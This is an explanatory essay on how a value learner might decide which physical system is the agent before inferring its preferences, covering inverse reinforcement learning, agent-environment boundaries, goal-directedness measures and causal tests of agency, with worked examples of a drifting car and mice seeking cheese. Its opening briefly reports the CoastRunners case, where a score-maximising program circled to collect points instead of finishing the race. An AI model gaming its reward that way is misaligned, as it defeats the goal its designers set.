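# How a value learner decides which physical system is the agent before inferring its preferences

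## What does a value learner need to know before it can infer anyone's preferences?

A value learner is a system that tries to infer what another system prefers so that it can act on those preferences. Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the idea because hand-written goals often go wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. A program trained to maximise its score never finished the course, because a bug let it collect points by crashing round in circles. A machine that learned its goals by watching people might avoid such mistakes.

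The best-developed way to infer preferences is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores every step a program takes, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000. By then, economists had worked for more than a decade on nearly the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields arrived at much the same equations.

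All of these methods begin with a record in which someone has already marked the agent, its observations and its actions. A general value learner, meant to work on any kind of mind, would have only a description of the physical world, which might contain an agent somewhere.

### What goes in and what comes out

Rawat and Rust describe both fields with one model, the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a. The agent's *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which its observations determine its actions, and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Its *utility function* assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. A reward function assigns a number to each step instead, and the agent in the model maximises the sum of its rewards, with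 later ones counting for less.

The input is a set of trajectories. The trajectory of individual i is a list of pairs (s_it, a_it): the state that i was in at time t, and what i did there. The output is a reward function under which those actions look like sensible choices. "Sensible" needs some slack in it, since real people in the same situation do not always do the same thing. The usual rule makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the value of taking that action, future consequences included, and σ is the amount of noise. With σ set to 1, taking logarithms gives:

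ln[π(a|s) / π(a′|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

If the choice affects nothing later, Q is the utility of the outcome. For someone who picks tea over coffee three times out of four, the utility of tea is then higher than that of coffee by ln 3, or about 1.10.

This works on a large scale. Rawat and Rust report that a model fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips recovered how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Using the model to recommend routes improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

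### What the labels settle

Anyone who writes down the state-action pair (s_it, a_it) has already decided which system is acting, where its inputs and outputs are, and which later system counts as the same agent.

In the Google Maps data, the letter i stands for a traveller, so the trip is treated as that person's choice before any inference starts. But some travellers simply follow the route their phone suggests, and then it is not obvious whether the trip reflects what the person wants or what the engineers built into the app.

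The letters s and a fix the *boundary* between a candidate system, which is any part of the world that might turn out to be an agent, and its surroundings. Even for one person driving one car, the boundary could go in several places. The driver's action could be the contraction of an arm muscle, the turn of the wheel, or the force of the tyres on the road. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) doubt that any one choice is uniquely right. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, their paper, uses a similar example from the physicist Niels Bohr, who imagined a person wielding a stick. The stick belongs with the person for some activities and with the surroundings for others. A *frame* is the whole set of choices about boundary, variables and scale that an observer makes before analysing a system.

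*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that it matters where the boundary between agent and environment is placed. Programs that learn to play Atari games commonly shrink the screen image first, and this step can be counted as part of the game or part of the player. The program runs exactly the same either way, but the optimal policy and the value of each state can change. In Jiang's smallest example, two situations come up equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Their values are 1 and 0 if the boundary lets the agent tell them apart, but otherwise they count as one situation with a value of 0.5. Another of Jiang's results bears directly on value learning. Demonstrations of optimal play can be completely useless to the learner when the demonstrator acts on details that the learner's boundary excludes.

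The agent's label i also stays fixed as time t passes, so the agent is treated as the same one throughout. That is uncontroversial for a person on a single car journey, but less clear for a firm that replaces its staff or a program after an update. A value learner relies on this label when it pools observations from different times and when it decides whose preferences to act on tomorrow.

A physical description of the world doesn't label the agent, its inputs or its outputs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so his inputs and outputs are clear. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same kind of parts as the rest of it. Demski and Garrabrant argue that agents like Emmy have no well-defined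 input and output channels. The people whose preferences a value learner is meant to infer are in Emmy's position. Inverse reinforcement learning can treat them like Alexei only because a researcher has already specified their inputs and outputs.

### One car, three answers

An invented example shows how much this matters. A car keeps drifting a little, and the driver steers back towards the lane centre 70% of the time. The car's lane-keeping software corrects five in six of the driver's errors, so the car stays in its lane 70% + (5/6 × 30%) = 95% of the time. Suppose that choice probability is proportional to exp(utility), as above, and that each choice has no later consequences. How strong is the preference for staying in lane?

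| Candidate system | What the learner counts | Odds | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Steers towards the centre 70% of the time | 70 to 30 | ln(70/30) = 0.85 |
| Software | Corrects five errors in six | 5 to 1 | ln 5 = 1.61 |
| Driver and car together | Stays in lane 95% of the time | 19 to 1 | ln 19 = 2.94 |

The same events give three answers because each answer measures a different quantity. The arithmetic is correct, and a longer record would make each figure more precise without bringing them closer together. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the division between agent and environment as specific to each agent. Here, the driver and the software are each part of the other's environment.

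The disagreement can change what a learner does. Suppose the driver also picks the faster of two routes four times in five, and the software has no influence on routes. The preference for the faster route is then ln 4 = 1.39, whether the learner looks at the driver alone or at the driver and car together. The preference for staying in lane is 0.85 for the driver and 2.94 for the pair. A learner that takes the driver as the agent will therefore conclude that the faster route matters more than staying in lane, while one that takes the pair as the agent will conclude the opposite. If they have to sacrifice one for the other, the two learners will make different choices.

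A value learner makes a similar error if it treats different people at different times as one agent. Suppose the "driver" is really two people who share the car equally, one of whom steers towards the centre 90% of the time and the other 50%. Their combined record shows the same 70% as before, so the learner infers the same preference of 0.85. Their separate preferences are ln 9 = 2.20 and zero, so 0.85 matches neither person, nor their average of 1.10.

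A *causal graph* of the car is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. Arrows run from the driver's steering to the car's position, from the steering to the software's correction, and from the correction to the position. An *intervention*, such as switching the software off, sets a variable, or the rule that governs it, from outside to see what else changes. If the driver carries on as before, the share of time spent in lane drops from 95% to 70%, and an observer who had only recorded the car's position can now separate the driver's contribution from the software's. But a driver who knew that the software was off might well take more care.

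### Fixing the boundary does not fix the preferences

The table measures reliability, not preference. A drowsy driver may care about the lane as much as an alert one and still miss it more often. This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning in general, even when nobody disputes the boundary.

One old and fairly mild part of the problem is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, as Rawat and Rust explain. For instance, giving the agent a bonus for entering a state and taking the bonus back when it leaves doesn't change its best course of action. If the agent's choices follow a known model of noise, observing it in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity, according to the work that *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on. The learner must still recognise the same agent in both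 environments, which is one of the labels again.

Armstrong and Mindermann identify an ambiguity that observing behaviour in more environments may not resolve. They split a policy into a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including its errors and biases. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a strange enough planner. For example, a driver may want to stay in lane and be fairly good at it, want to leave the lane and be bad at it, or want nothing and steer out of habit. All three accounts predict the same steering. Whatever a learner does without further assumptions, its shortfall from the best possible result, under some reward function consistent with everything it has seen, is at least half of the worst shortfall that any behaviour could produce.

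The natural reply is to prefer the simplest account. A standard measure of simplicity is *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies something. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) uses a relative version, the length of the shortest program that outputs one string when given another. Both lengths depend on the programming language, but for any two languages the difference is at most a fixed constant.

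Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not help. A planner and a reward function together generate the policy, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. The strange accounts come close to that minimum, because once the policy has been described, adding "and it wants nothing" takes hardly any more bits. A sensible account of a person has to include many particular facts about human error, such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about the strange accounts, assuming a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that the sensible account is longer, and support this with evidence of how much people disagree about what is rational. But the most troubling case does not depend on the conjecture. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function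 and the planner turns the driver who wants to stay in lane into the one who wants to leave it, and the description stays about as long as it was before.

They conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes, which it cannot get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and the exp(utility) rule in the car example is one.

Uncertainty about the agent's boundary adds further ambiguity, because each candidate boundary has its own policy, and each policy has its own full range of possible planners and reward functions. Assumptions about human error can help resolve the ambiguity between planners and reward functions, but only once the boundary is settled. For example, the assumption that tired drivers drift helps only if the learner has established that the policy it observes is the human's alone, rather than that of the human plus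 a lane-keeping system.

### Ways of finding the agent

Existing proposals use different kinds of evidence to find the agent. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) tests whether a goal explains a system's behaviour better than a plain input-output rule does. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, but it takes the system and its boundary as given. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) relies on interventions. It counts a system as an agent if the system would adapt its policy when its actions had different effects on the world, as a driver might on learning that the software was off. Work associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston looks for a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, makes what lies inside it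 statistically independent of what lies outside. Another proposal gives every physical structure some weight as a possible agent and infers the agent's location and values together. The last proposal looks for running programs, wherever in the physical world they run, instead of a particular place.

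## Can an agent be recognised by how well a goal explains its behaviour?

The intentional stance is one of several ways to predict what something will do. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts with the *physical stance*, in which the observer works out what a thing consists of and what is acting on it, and applies the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, the observer ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will behave as designed. This is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, the observer ignores the design too, works out what a rational agent in the thing's situation ought to believe and want, and predicts that the thing will do whatever serves those wants. Someone who has never seen a chess computer's program can still predict that the computer won't take a knight if it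 would lose a rook a few moves later as a result.

Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail by the intentional stance, which treats it as having beliefs and desires, really does have them. One objection is that the stance works on everything, and Dennett tests this on the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, it should stay put, and it does. Dennett replies that this prediction adds nothing, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. Observers are always free to adopt the stance or not, as *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also holds, but Dennett insists that whether it succeeds is a matter of fact.

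Orseau and colleagues set the design stance aside and compare the physical and intentional stances on three examples from a later essay by Dennett. The first is a falling stone, which traces a parabola. Newton's laws predict this path, but the hypothesis that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it takes that path rather than another. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that plays go at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at go" is very short. The network only reacts to the board, so a system can count as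 an agent in this sense without planning.

### Devices against agents

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. A *device* is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next output, based on the inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* is a utility function together with a policy that mostly takes the best action according to that function. Any policy is also a rule from inputs to outputs, so one could describe every agent as a device. The agent description derives the rule from a goal instead of stating it directly.

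The observer doesn't know which device or which agent the system might be, so the method takes a weighted average, or *mixture*, over the possibilities:

M_d(y|x) = Σ w_d · d(y|x)

M_g(y|x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y|x)

Here x is the sequence of inputs and y the sequence of outputs. The upper sum runs over devices d and the lower one over utility functions u. The weights w are the probabilities that the observer gives to each of them beforehand, and they add up to 1 in each sum. M_d is therefore the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is some device or other, and M_g is its probability if the system is some agent or other. With a prior probability of one half for each, Bayes' rule gives:

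P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Since real agents make mistakes, each agent in the mixture takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Nobody knows the error rate ε in advance, so the method also averages over its possible values.

To test the idea, Orseau and colleagues built a small grid world in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon is a possible goal. The devices react only to the kind of cell directly ahead and to the triangle's last move. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves give 24 situations. A fixed rule assigns one of four moves to each situation, so there are 4²⁴ such rules, or more than 10¹⁴. The mixture also includes noisy versions of these rules.

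The table gives the negative log-likelihood of several paths under each mixture, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the mixture assigned to the whole path. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
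| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

For the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, the agent mixture gave the path a probability of e^(−11.31), about 12 in a million, and the device mixture gave it e^(−18.16), about 13 in a billion. The priors are equal, so the odds in favour of an agent are e^(18.16 − 11.31) = e^6.85, or about 944 to 1, which is a probability of 944/945, or 0.999. The 66-step route gives higher odds, about 98,000 to 1, despite its detours. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps.

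For the random path, the same calculation gives a 92% probability of a device, even though neither description fits the path well. A fair four-sided die gives every move a probability of 1/4, so its negative log-likelihood over 100 moves is 100 × ln 4 = 138.63, which is lower than that of either description. Bayes' rule compares only the candidates it is given, and Orseau and colleagues assume that every path comes from either a device or an agent. A value learner that relied on the posterior alone might conclude that something has a goal because the available devices explain its behaviour even worse.

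### When the goal changes

Another path looks as if someone changed their mind. The triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one instead. An agent with a single fixed goal would have to be very clumsy to move like this, and the path's negative log-likelihood under that model is 92.14. Under the device model it is only 64.49, so the odds favour the device by about a trillion to one.

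Orseau and colleagues then allow the goal to change. At step t, their revised agent switches to a different goal with probability 1/(t+1), so switches become less likely over time. This lowers the negative log-likelihood to 30.30 and raises the probability that the system is an agent to almost 1. For a 50-step path without any switches, allowing them adds at most ln 51, or only about 3.9, to the agent's negative log-likelihood. Each actual switch adds a further penalty, so a system that changed its goal at every step would gain nothing.

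The triangle's path was the same in both calculations, but changing the definition of an agent reversed the conclusion. Allowing an agent's goal to switch has a drawback for a value learner. If two drivers with different habits take turns at the wheel, a model that allows such switches may fit their combined record very well. It would then represent them as one driver whose goal sometimes changes.

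### What else the verdict depends on

The wall-following path shows how much the result depends on the list of goals. Orseau and colleagues argue that we don't need to describe the triangle as trying to avoid walls, because "when there is a wall in front, turn right" is a simple enough rule to explain its path. They may well be right, but their calculation doesn't test this. The figure of 45.55 measures how badly the balloons explain the path, and avoiding walls was not among the four goals.

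The devices and the agents also have different inputs. A device reacts to the cell ahead of it and its last move, whereas an agent chooses its move using its row and column and a complete map of the grid. A device that knew its row and column could reproduce a direct trip to a balloon by following rules such as "in this square, go left", although listing the rules would make its description long. Some of the agent's advantage may therefore come from the information the modeller gave it.

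The right verdict also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. In these experiments, a person could choose all the triangle's moves, including the ones that went round in circles. "Device" is a reasonable verdict for the triangle alone, but it would be wrong for the triangle and the person who moved it for a purpose, taken together.

A more general version of the method would replace the hand-picked list of devices with every computable device, each weighted by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its description length in bits. But one of these devices is an interpreter that takes any goal and works out the best actions. Describing an agent as a device therefore takes at most the interpreter's length in extra bits, so the evidence in favour of an agent has a fixed upper limit, however long the agent behaves sensibly.

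Orseau and colleagues also suggest penalising devices for the time they take to compute their outputs, which would penalise the interpreter heavily. But agents in this comparison aren't penalised for the time they spend planning, and with that advantage everything might start to look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose a larger penalty on complicated goals, for example 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). The system's behaviour doesn't determine how large that penalty should be. They call the result a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

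### Measuring a goal against chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) leave out devices and compare a goal's predictions with random guessing. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, applies to any variable in a causal graph that someone has picked out as a possible decision. The better the variable's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is optimising a particular utility function, the more goal-directed the variable is towards that function.

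A utility function makes no predictions until one adds an assumption about how good the agent is at pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, and for each level they find the most random policy that reaches it. Entropy is the standard measure of randomness, which explains the name. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it does. For a single decision, such a policy has the form:

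π_β(a|s) = exp(β·U(a,s)) / Σ exp(β·U(a′,s))

The sum runs over all available actions a′, and U(a,s) is the expected utility of taking action a in situation s. This is the usual rule from inverse reinforcement learning, with β in place of 1/σ. An agent with β = 0 acts at random, one with a large β almost always takes the best action, and one with a negative β tends to take the worst. The score uses whichever β gives the best predictions:

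MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(a|s) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions. The average runs over what the system actually does. When there are several decisions, their terms add up.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. If getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1, the best-fitting β is ln 2, since e^(ln 2) = 2, e^(−ln 2) = 0.5, and 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random would give ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

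Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because the units of utility are arbitrary. Reversing the sign of every utility also leaves it unchanged, so a mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 towards the utility function that rewards getting it. The sign of β shows whether the mouse gets more or less cheese than a random mouse would, but not whether a mouse that keeps missing the cheese dislikes it or likes it and chooses badly. This is the minus-sign problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

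If nobody knows what the mouse wants, the method tries a whole class of utility functions and reports the highest score. Here the mouse can only prefer cheese, prefer no cheese, or not care. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it step by step to improve the predictions.

They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than it meant to go. The reward is 10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

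In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made an optimal policy err more and more often. Its score towards the actual reward function was 2.4 at a 10% error rate, 0.5 at 40% and almost zero at 60%. When the method searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the scores at those error rates were 26.1, 6.2 and 1.0.

In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. An optimal policy's score towards the actual reward function fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 18.9 with four. This makes sense if the score measures evidence of deliberate pursuit, because more policies succeed at an easy task by accident. Its score towards the best-fitting utility function hardly changed, from 34.3 to 35.4. They explain that the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that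 rewards only those squares predicts it better than the actual reward does.

The measure detects that the policy has a goal, but it gives the highest score to the wrong utility function. If the nearest squares became unavailable, a value learner that had adopted this function would not treat the others as equally good. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the search can get stuck, so its results are only lower bounds. With one goal square, the search found nothing better than 34.3, although the actual reward function scored 37.8.

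### What a score of zero means

A policy scores zero towards a utility function when its expected utility equals that of random choice, even if the policy itself isn't random. A mouse that always turns left, in a corridor where the cheese is equally often on either side, gets the cheese half the time, just as a random mouse would. It therefore scores zero, even though its behaviour is perfectly predictable. Orseau and colleagues' method could classify this mouse as a device, whereas MacDermott and colleagues' score only shows that cheese doesn't help to explain where it goes.

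Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, challenge the definition with several variations on the mouse example. They remove the cheese, so that wandering is as good a way to get cheese as any other, and argue that any agent would then be goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. Next they replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move. MacDermott and colleagues have a partial answer, since they prove that nothing can score above zero towards a utility function it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. The proof does prevent false positives here, but a hungry mouse in an empty maze gets the same zero as the stone. A value learner should therefore take zero to mean "no evidence of this goal" and not "no such goal", which is also how MacDermott and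 colleagues read it.

The choice of variables can also distort the score. If the mouse is looking for warmth but nobody has measured the temperature, its score may be misleadingly low. If goals can be defined over a system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. A lectern would then count as wanting to stay put. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring goals only over outcomes.

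A clear positive score may still leave the goal vague. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any piece like it, any cheese at all, or only to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that such goals are hard to tell apart without precise definitions. In a corridor with one piece of cheese, all these goals predict the same movements. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, its score towards the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score towards the final one. This helps in detecting agents, because an agent with plans for next week will already show signs of pursuing something tomorrow. But a learner that picks the goal with the highest score may mistake an intermediate outcome for the agent's final goal.

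Dennett thinks that this kind of vagueness shrinks as systems become more complicated. A thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so it hardly has beliefs about heat in particular. As one adds eyes, ears, knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, the thermostat will work properly in fewer other settings. People are far more complicated, so observers should rarely find two very different interpretations that fit a person equally well, though Dennett accepts that this is possible in principle.

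Low scores can come from a lack of ability as well as a lack of interest. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means that the agent does as well as it can, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has. The same correction would help with the drowsy driver who keeps drifting out of lane. But it requires a separate estimate of what the driver can do, and it assumes that the driver and the task have already been identified.

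Other researchers look inside the system. Arghal, Chen and colleagues write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) that there is still no established method for attributing goals reliably. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. When the grid also contained a key that served no purpose, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model had a slight preference for keys or had misunderstood the task.

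Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small programs for reading information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a map showing roughly where the model and its goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Such evidence can help show whether an agent wants something else or is wrong about where things are. But a general value learner would not already know which network to examine, as the researchers did.

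### Where the candidates come from

The methods of Orseau and colleagues and of MacDermott and colleagues score a candidate system whose inputs and outputs someone has already specified, but they don't propose candidates. Scoring every possible system would be impractical, because even a world of 100 particles contains 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible groups of particles, and each group allows many choices of inputs and outputs.

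A wide search would also make the prior probability of one half unsuitable, since that figure suits a candidate that someone already has reason to suspect. If a learner examines arbitrary parts of the world, perhaps only one in a million of them is an agent. The triangle that went straight to its balloon provided evidence of 944 to 1, but with prior odds of a million to one against, the probability that it is an agent is still only about 0.1%. The 66-step route would raise the probability to about 9%. A learner that searched this widely would need much longer records before it could trust any single result.

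Choosing the candidate with the highest score doesn't work either. In the example of the drifting car with lane-keeping software, if each candidate faces a simple two-way choice, MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives 0.08 for the driver, 0.24 for the software and 0.49 for the driver and car together. The pair scores highest because it keeps to the lane most reliably, but that is no reason to act on its preferences instead of the driver's. Larger candidates also have an advantage because the maximum score rises by ln n for each additional decision with n options.

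MacDermott and colleagues also need to run different policies in the environment, so they can't compute the score from recorded observations alone. The environment may also contain other agents. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the standard ways of solving such problems soon require too much computation, because the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A learner that doesn't treat the second mouse as an agent can completely misread the first one's behaviour.

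### Small choices and lucky rocks

Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' approach fails when a system has very few possible behaviours. Describing a system by its goal is useful when the goal is shorter than a list of what the system does, but for such a system the list may already be very short. In the grid world, for example, the probability that the system is an agent can't exceed two thirds after a single move, even if that move is the best one for all four balloons. If it is the best move for one balloon while each of the others has a different best move, the probability stays at exactly one half.

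More observations don't always help. A mouse that sees cheese on the left or right and then turns left or right can follow only four fixed rules: always go left, always go right, go towards the cheese, or go away from it. "Go towards the cheese" is about as short as "it wants the cheese", and in this corridor the two descriptions always predict the same turn.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure does give such a mouse a score, 0.69 for a single choice. It can score so few actions only because it compares the goal with chance rather than with a rule. A clockwork mouse built to roll towards cheese would also score 0.69, so the measure doesn't test whether a device would explain the actions equally well.

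Kenton and colleagues' other objection is that a system can do the right thing by accident. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, so a method based only on behaviour may count it as an agent. I expect the Bayesian comparison to avoid this error in this particular example, because "it stays where it is" is a very short description of the rock as a device.

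 A complicated object that happened to suit some goal would have no such protection, although accidents of that kind should be rarer.

The later measure does not solve the problem. If the rock has only one possible position, it has no decision to make and scores zero. But a modeller might include a variable with two values, blocking the pipe and leaving it open. The rock always blocks the pipe, so it scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that always reaches the cheese. The proof that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect doesn't exclude the rock, because the rock affects the water.

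MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes behaviour only under the observed conditions. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. A utility function may also predict well only because it coincides with the real goal in those conditions. They suggest that interventions might expose such coincidences, and leave this to future work. If someone widened the pipe, for example, the rock would stay as it was while the water flowed past, whereas an agent that wanted to stop the water and knew about the change would act differently.

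## Can experiments show which parts of a system are making decisions?

Widening the pipe tests the rock, and Kenton and colleagues use this kind of test to define an agent. They propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. One of their examples is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm found out, it would probably change its price.

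A system with simple behavior can meet this definition. A mouse that can only turn left or right has so few possible policies that it is hard to tell apart from a simple device, but it can still switch policies. The observer doesn't need to know in advance which system is the agent or what it wants, because the experiments should reveal both.

### Events and the rules behind them

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it sometimes slips and ends up on the opposite side. One of the outer squares contains cheese. The causal graph has three variables: D is the direction the mouse tries to go, X is the square it ends up in, and U is whether it gets the cheese. Arrows run from D to X and from X to U.

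These are *object-level variables*, which describe what happens on one occasion. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how the object-level variable depends on the variables with arrows into it. The mechanism of X is the chance that the mouse moves the way it intended, and the mechanism of U is the chance that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy, or decision rule. A graph with both kinds of variable is a *mechanised causal graph*.

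Arrows may also run from one mechanism to another, and the method depends on these arrows. Researchers who build causal models commonly assume there are none. Air gets colder with altitude in the same way in a flat country and a mountainous one, so the rule that links temperature to altitude doesn't respond to how common high ground is. But if someone moves the cheese and the mouse learns of it, the mouse's rule changes and it starts going the other way.

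An experimenter can intervene on a single event or on the mechanism behind it. Picking up the mouse and dropping it in the right-hand square sets X once, too late for the mouse to change its policy. Putting down sand makes the floor less slippery from then on, and the mouse can learn from that. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that the mouse plays the game repeatedly. The experimenter makes a change that lasts for every round, waits until the mouse's behaviour settles, and then measures its policy.

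### Moving the cheese

At the start, the mouse moves as it intended with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that tries to go right can get the cheese in two ways. It can move right when the cheese is there, or slip to the left when the cheese happens to be on the left. The chances of success are:

Trying right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Trying left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

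The mouse should therefore try to go right. The table shows how this changes when the experimenter alters the floor or moves the cheese.

| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success when trying right | Success when trying left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
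| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Moving the cheese swaps the chances of success for trying left and trying right, so a mouse that knows about the move will change its rule. A floor so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way has the same effect. If p is the chance of moving as intended and q is the chance that the cheese is on the right, the advantage of trying right over trying left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The best direction reverses when one of the two probabilities drops below one half, and reverses again when the other does too.

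In the last row, the floor is only a little more slippery than at the start, and the best choice is still to go right. An experimenter who tried only this change would see no response and might conclude that the mouse doesn't care about the floor. The full procedure avoids this mistake by trying every available setting. For each pair of variables, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, varies one of the two and checks whether the other changes. If it changes under any setting of the remaining variables, the experimenter adds an arrow to the graph.

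Here the mouse's rule changes in response to the floor and the cheese, but changing the rule affects neither of them. For example, training the mouse always to go left would leave the ice as slippery as before.

Holding the other variables fixed also prevents the experimenter from mistaking an indirect response for a direct one. Suppose a second mouse always follows the first. When the cheese moves, both mice eventually go the other way, so both seem to be responding to the cheese. If the experimenter moves the cheese but keeps the first mouse's rule fixed, the second mouse behaves as before, which shows that it was responding only to the first mouse.

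### Telling ends from means

The mouse responds to the floor, but presumably it doesn't value any square for its own sake. The experimenter can check this by cutting the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, for example by feeding the mouse half the time wherever it ends up. Once the mouse knows this, a more slippery floor gives it no reason to change its rule, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The mouse also responds to the cheese, but the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is no link to cut and the cheese counts as something the mouse wants for its own sake.

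A second cut tests whether the mouse responds because of what its choice will cause. The experimenter now puts the mouse in a random square whichever way it tries to go. A mouse that knows this has no reason to change direction when the cheese moves, so its response should disappear.

Without this test, a marble could be mistaken for a decision-maker. If the cheese were heavy enough to tilt the floor, a marble in the middle square would roll towards it. Moving the cheese would change the marble's direction, just as it changed the mouse's. But the marble would still roll towards the cheese if its movement had no further effect on anything, so it fails the test.

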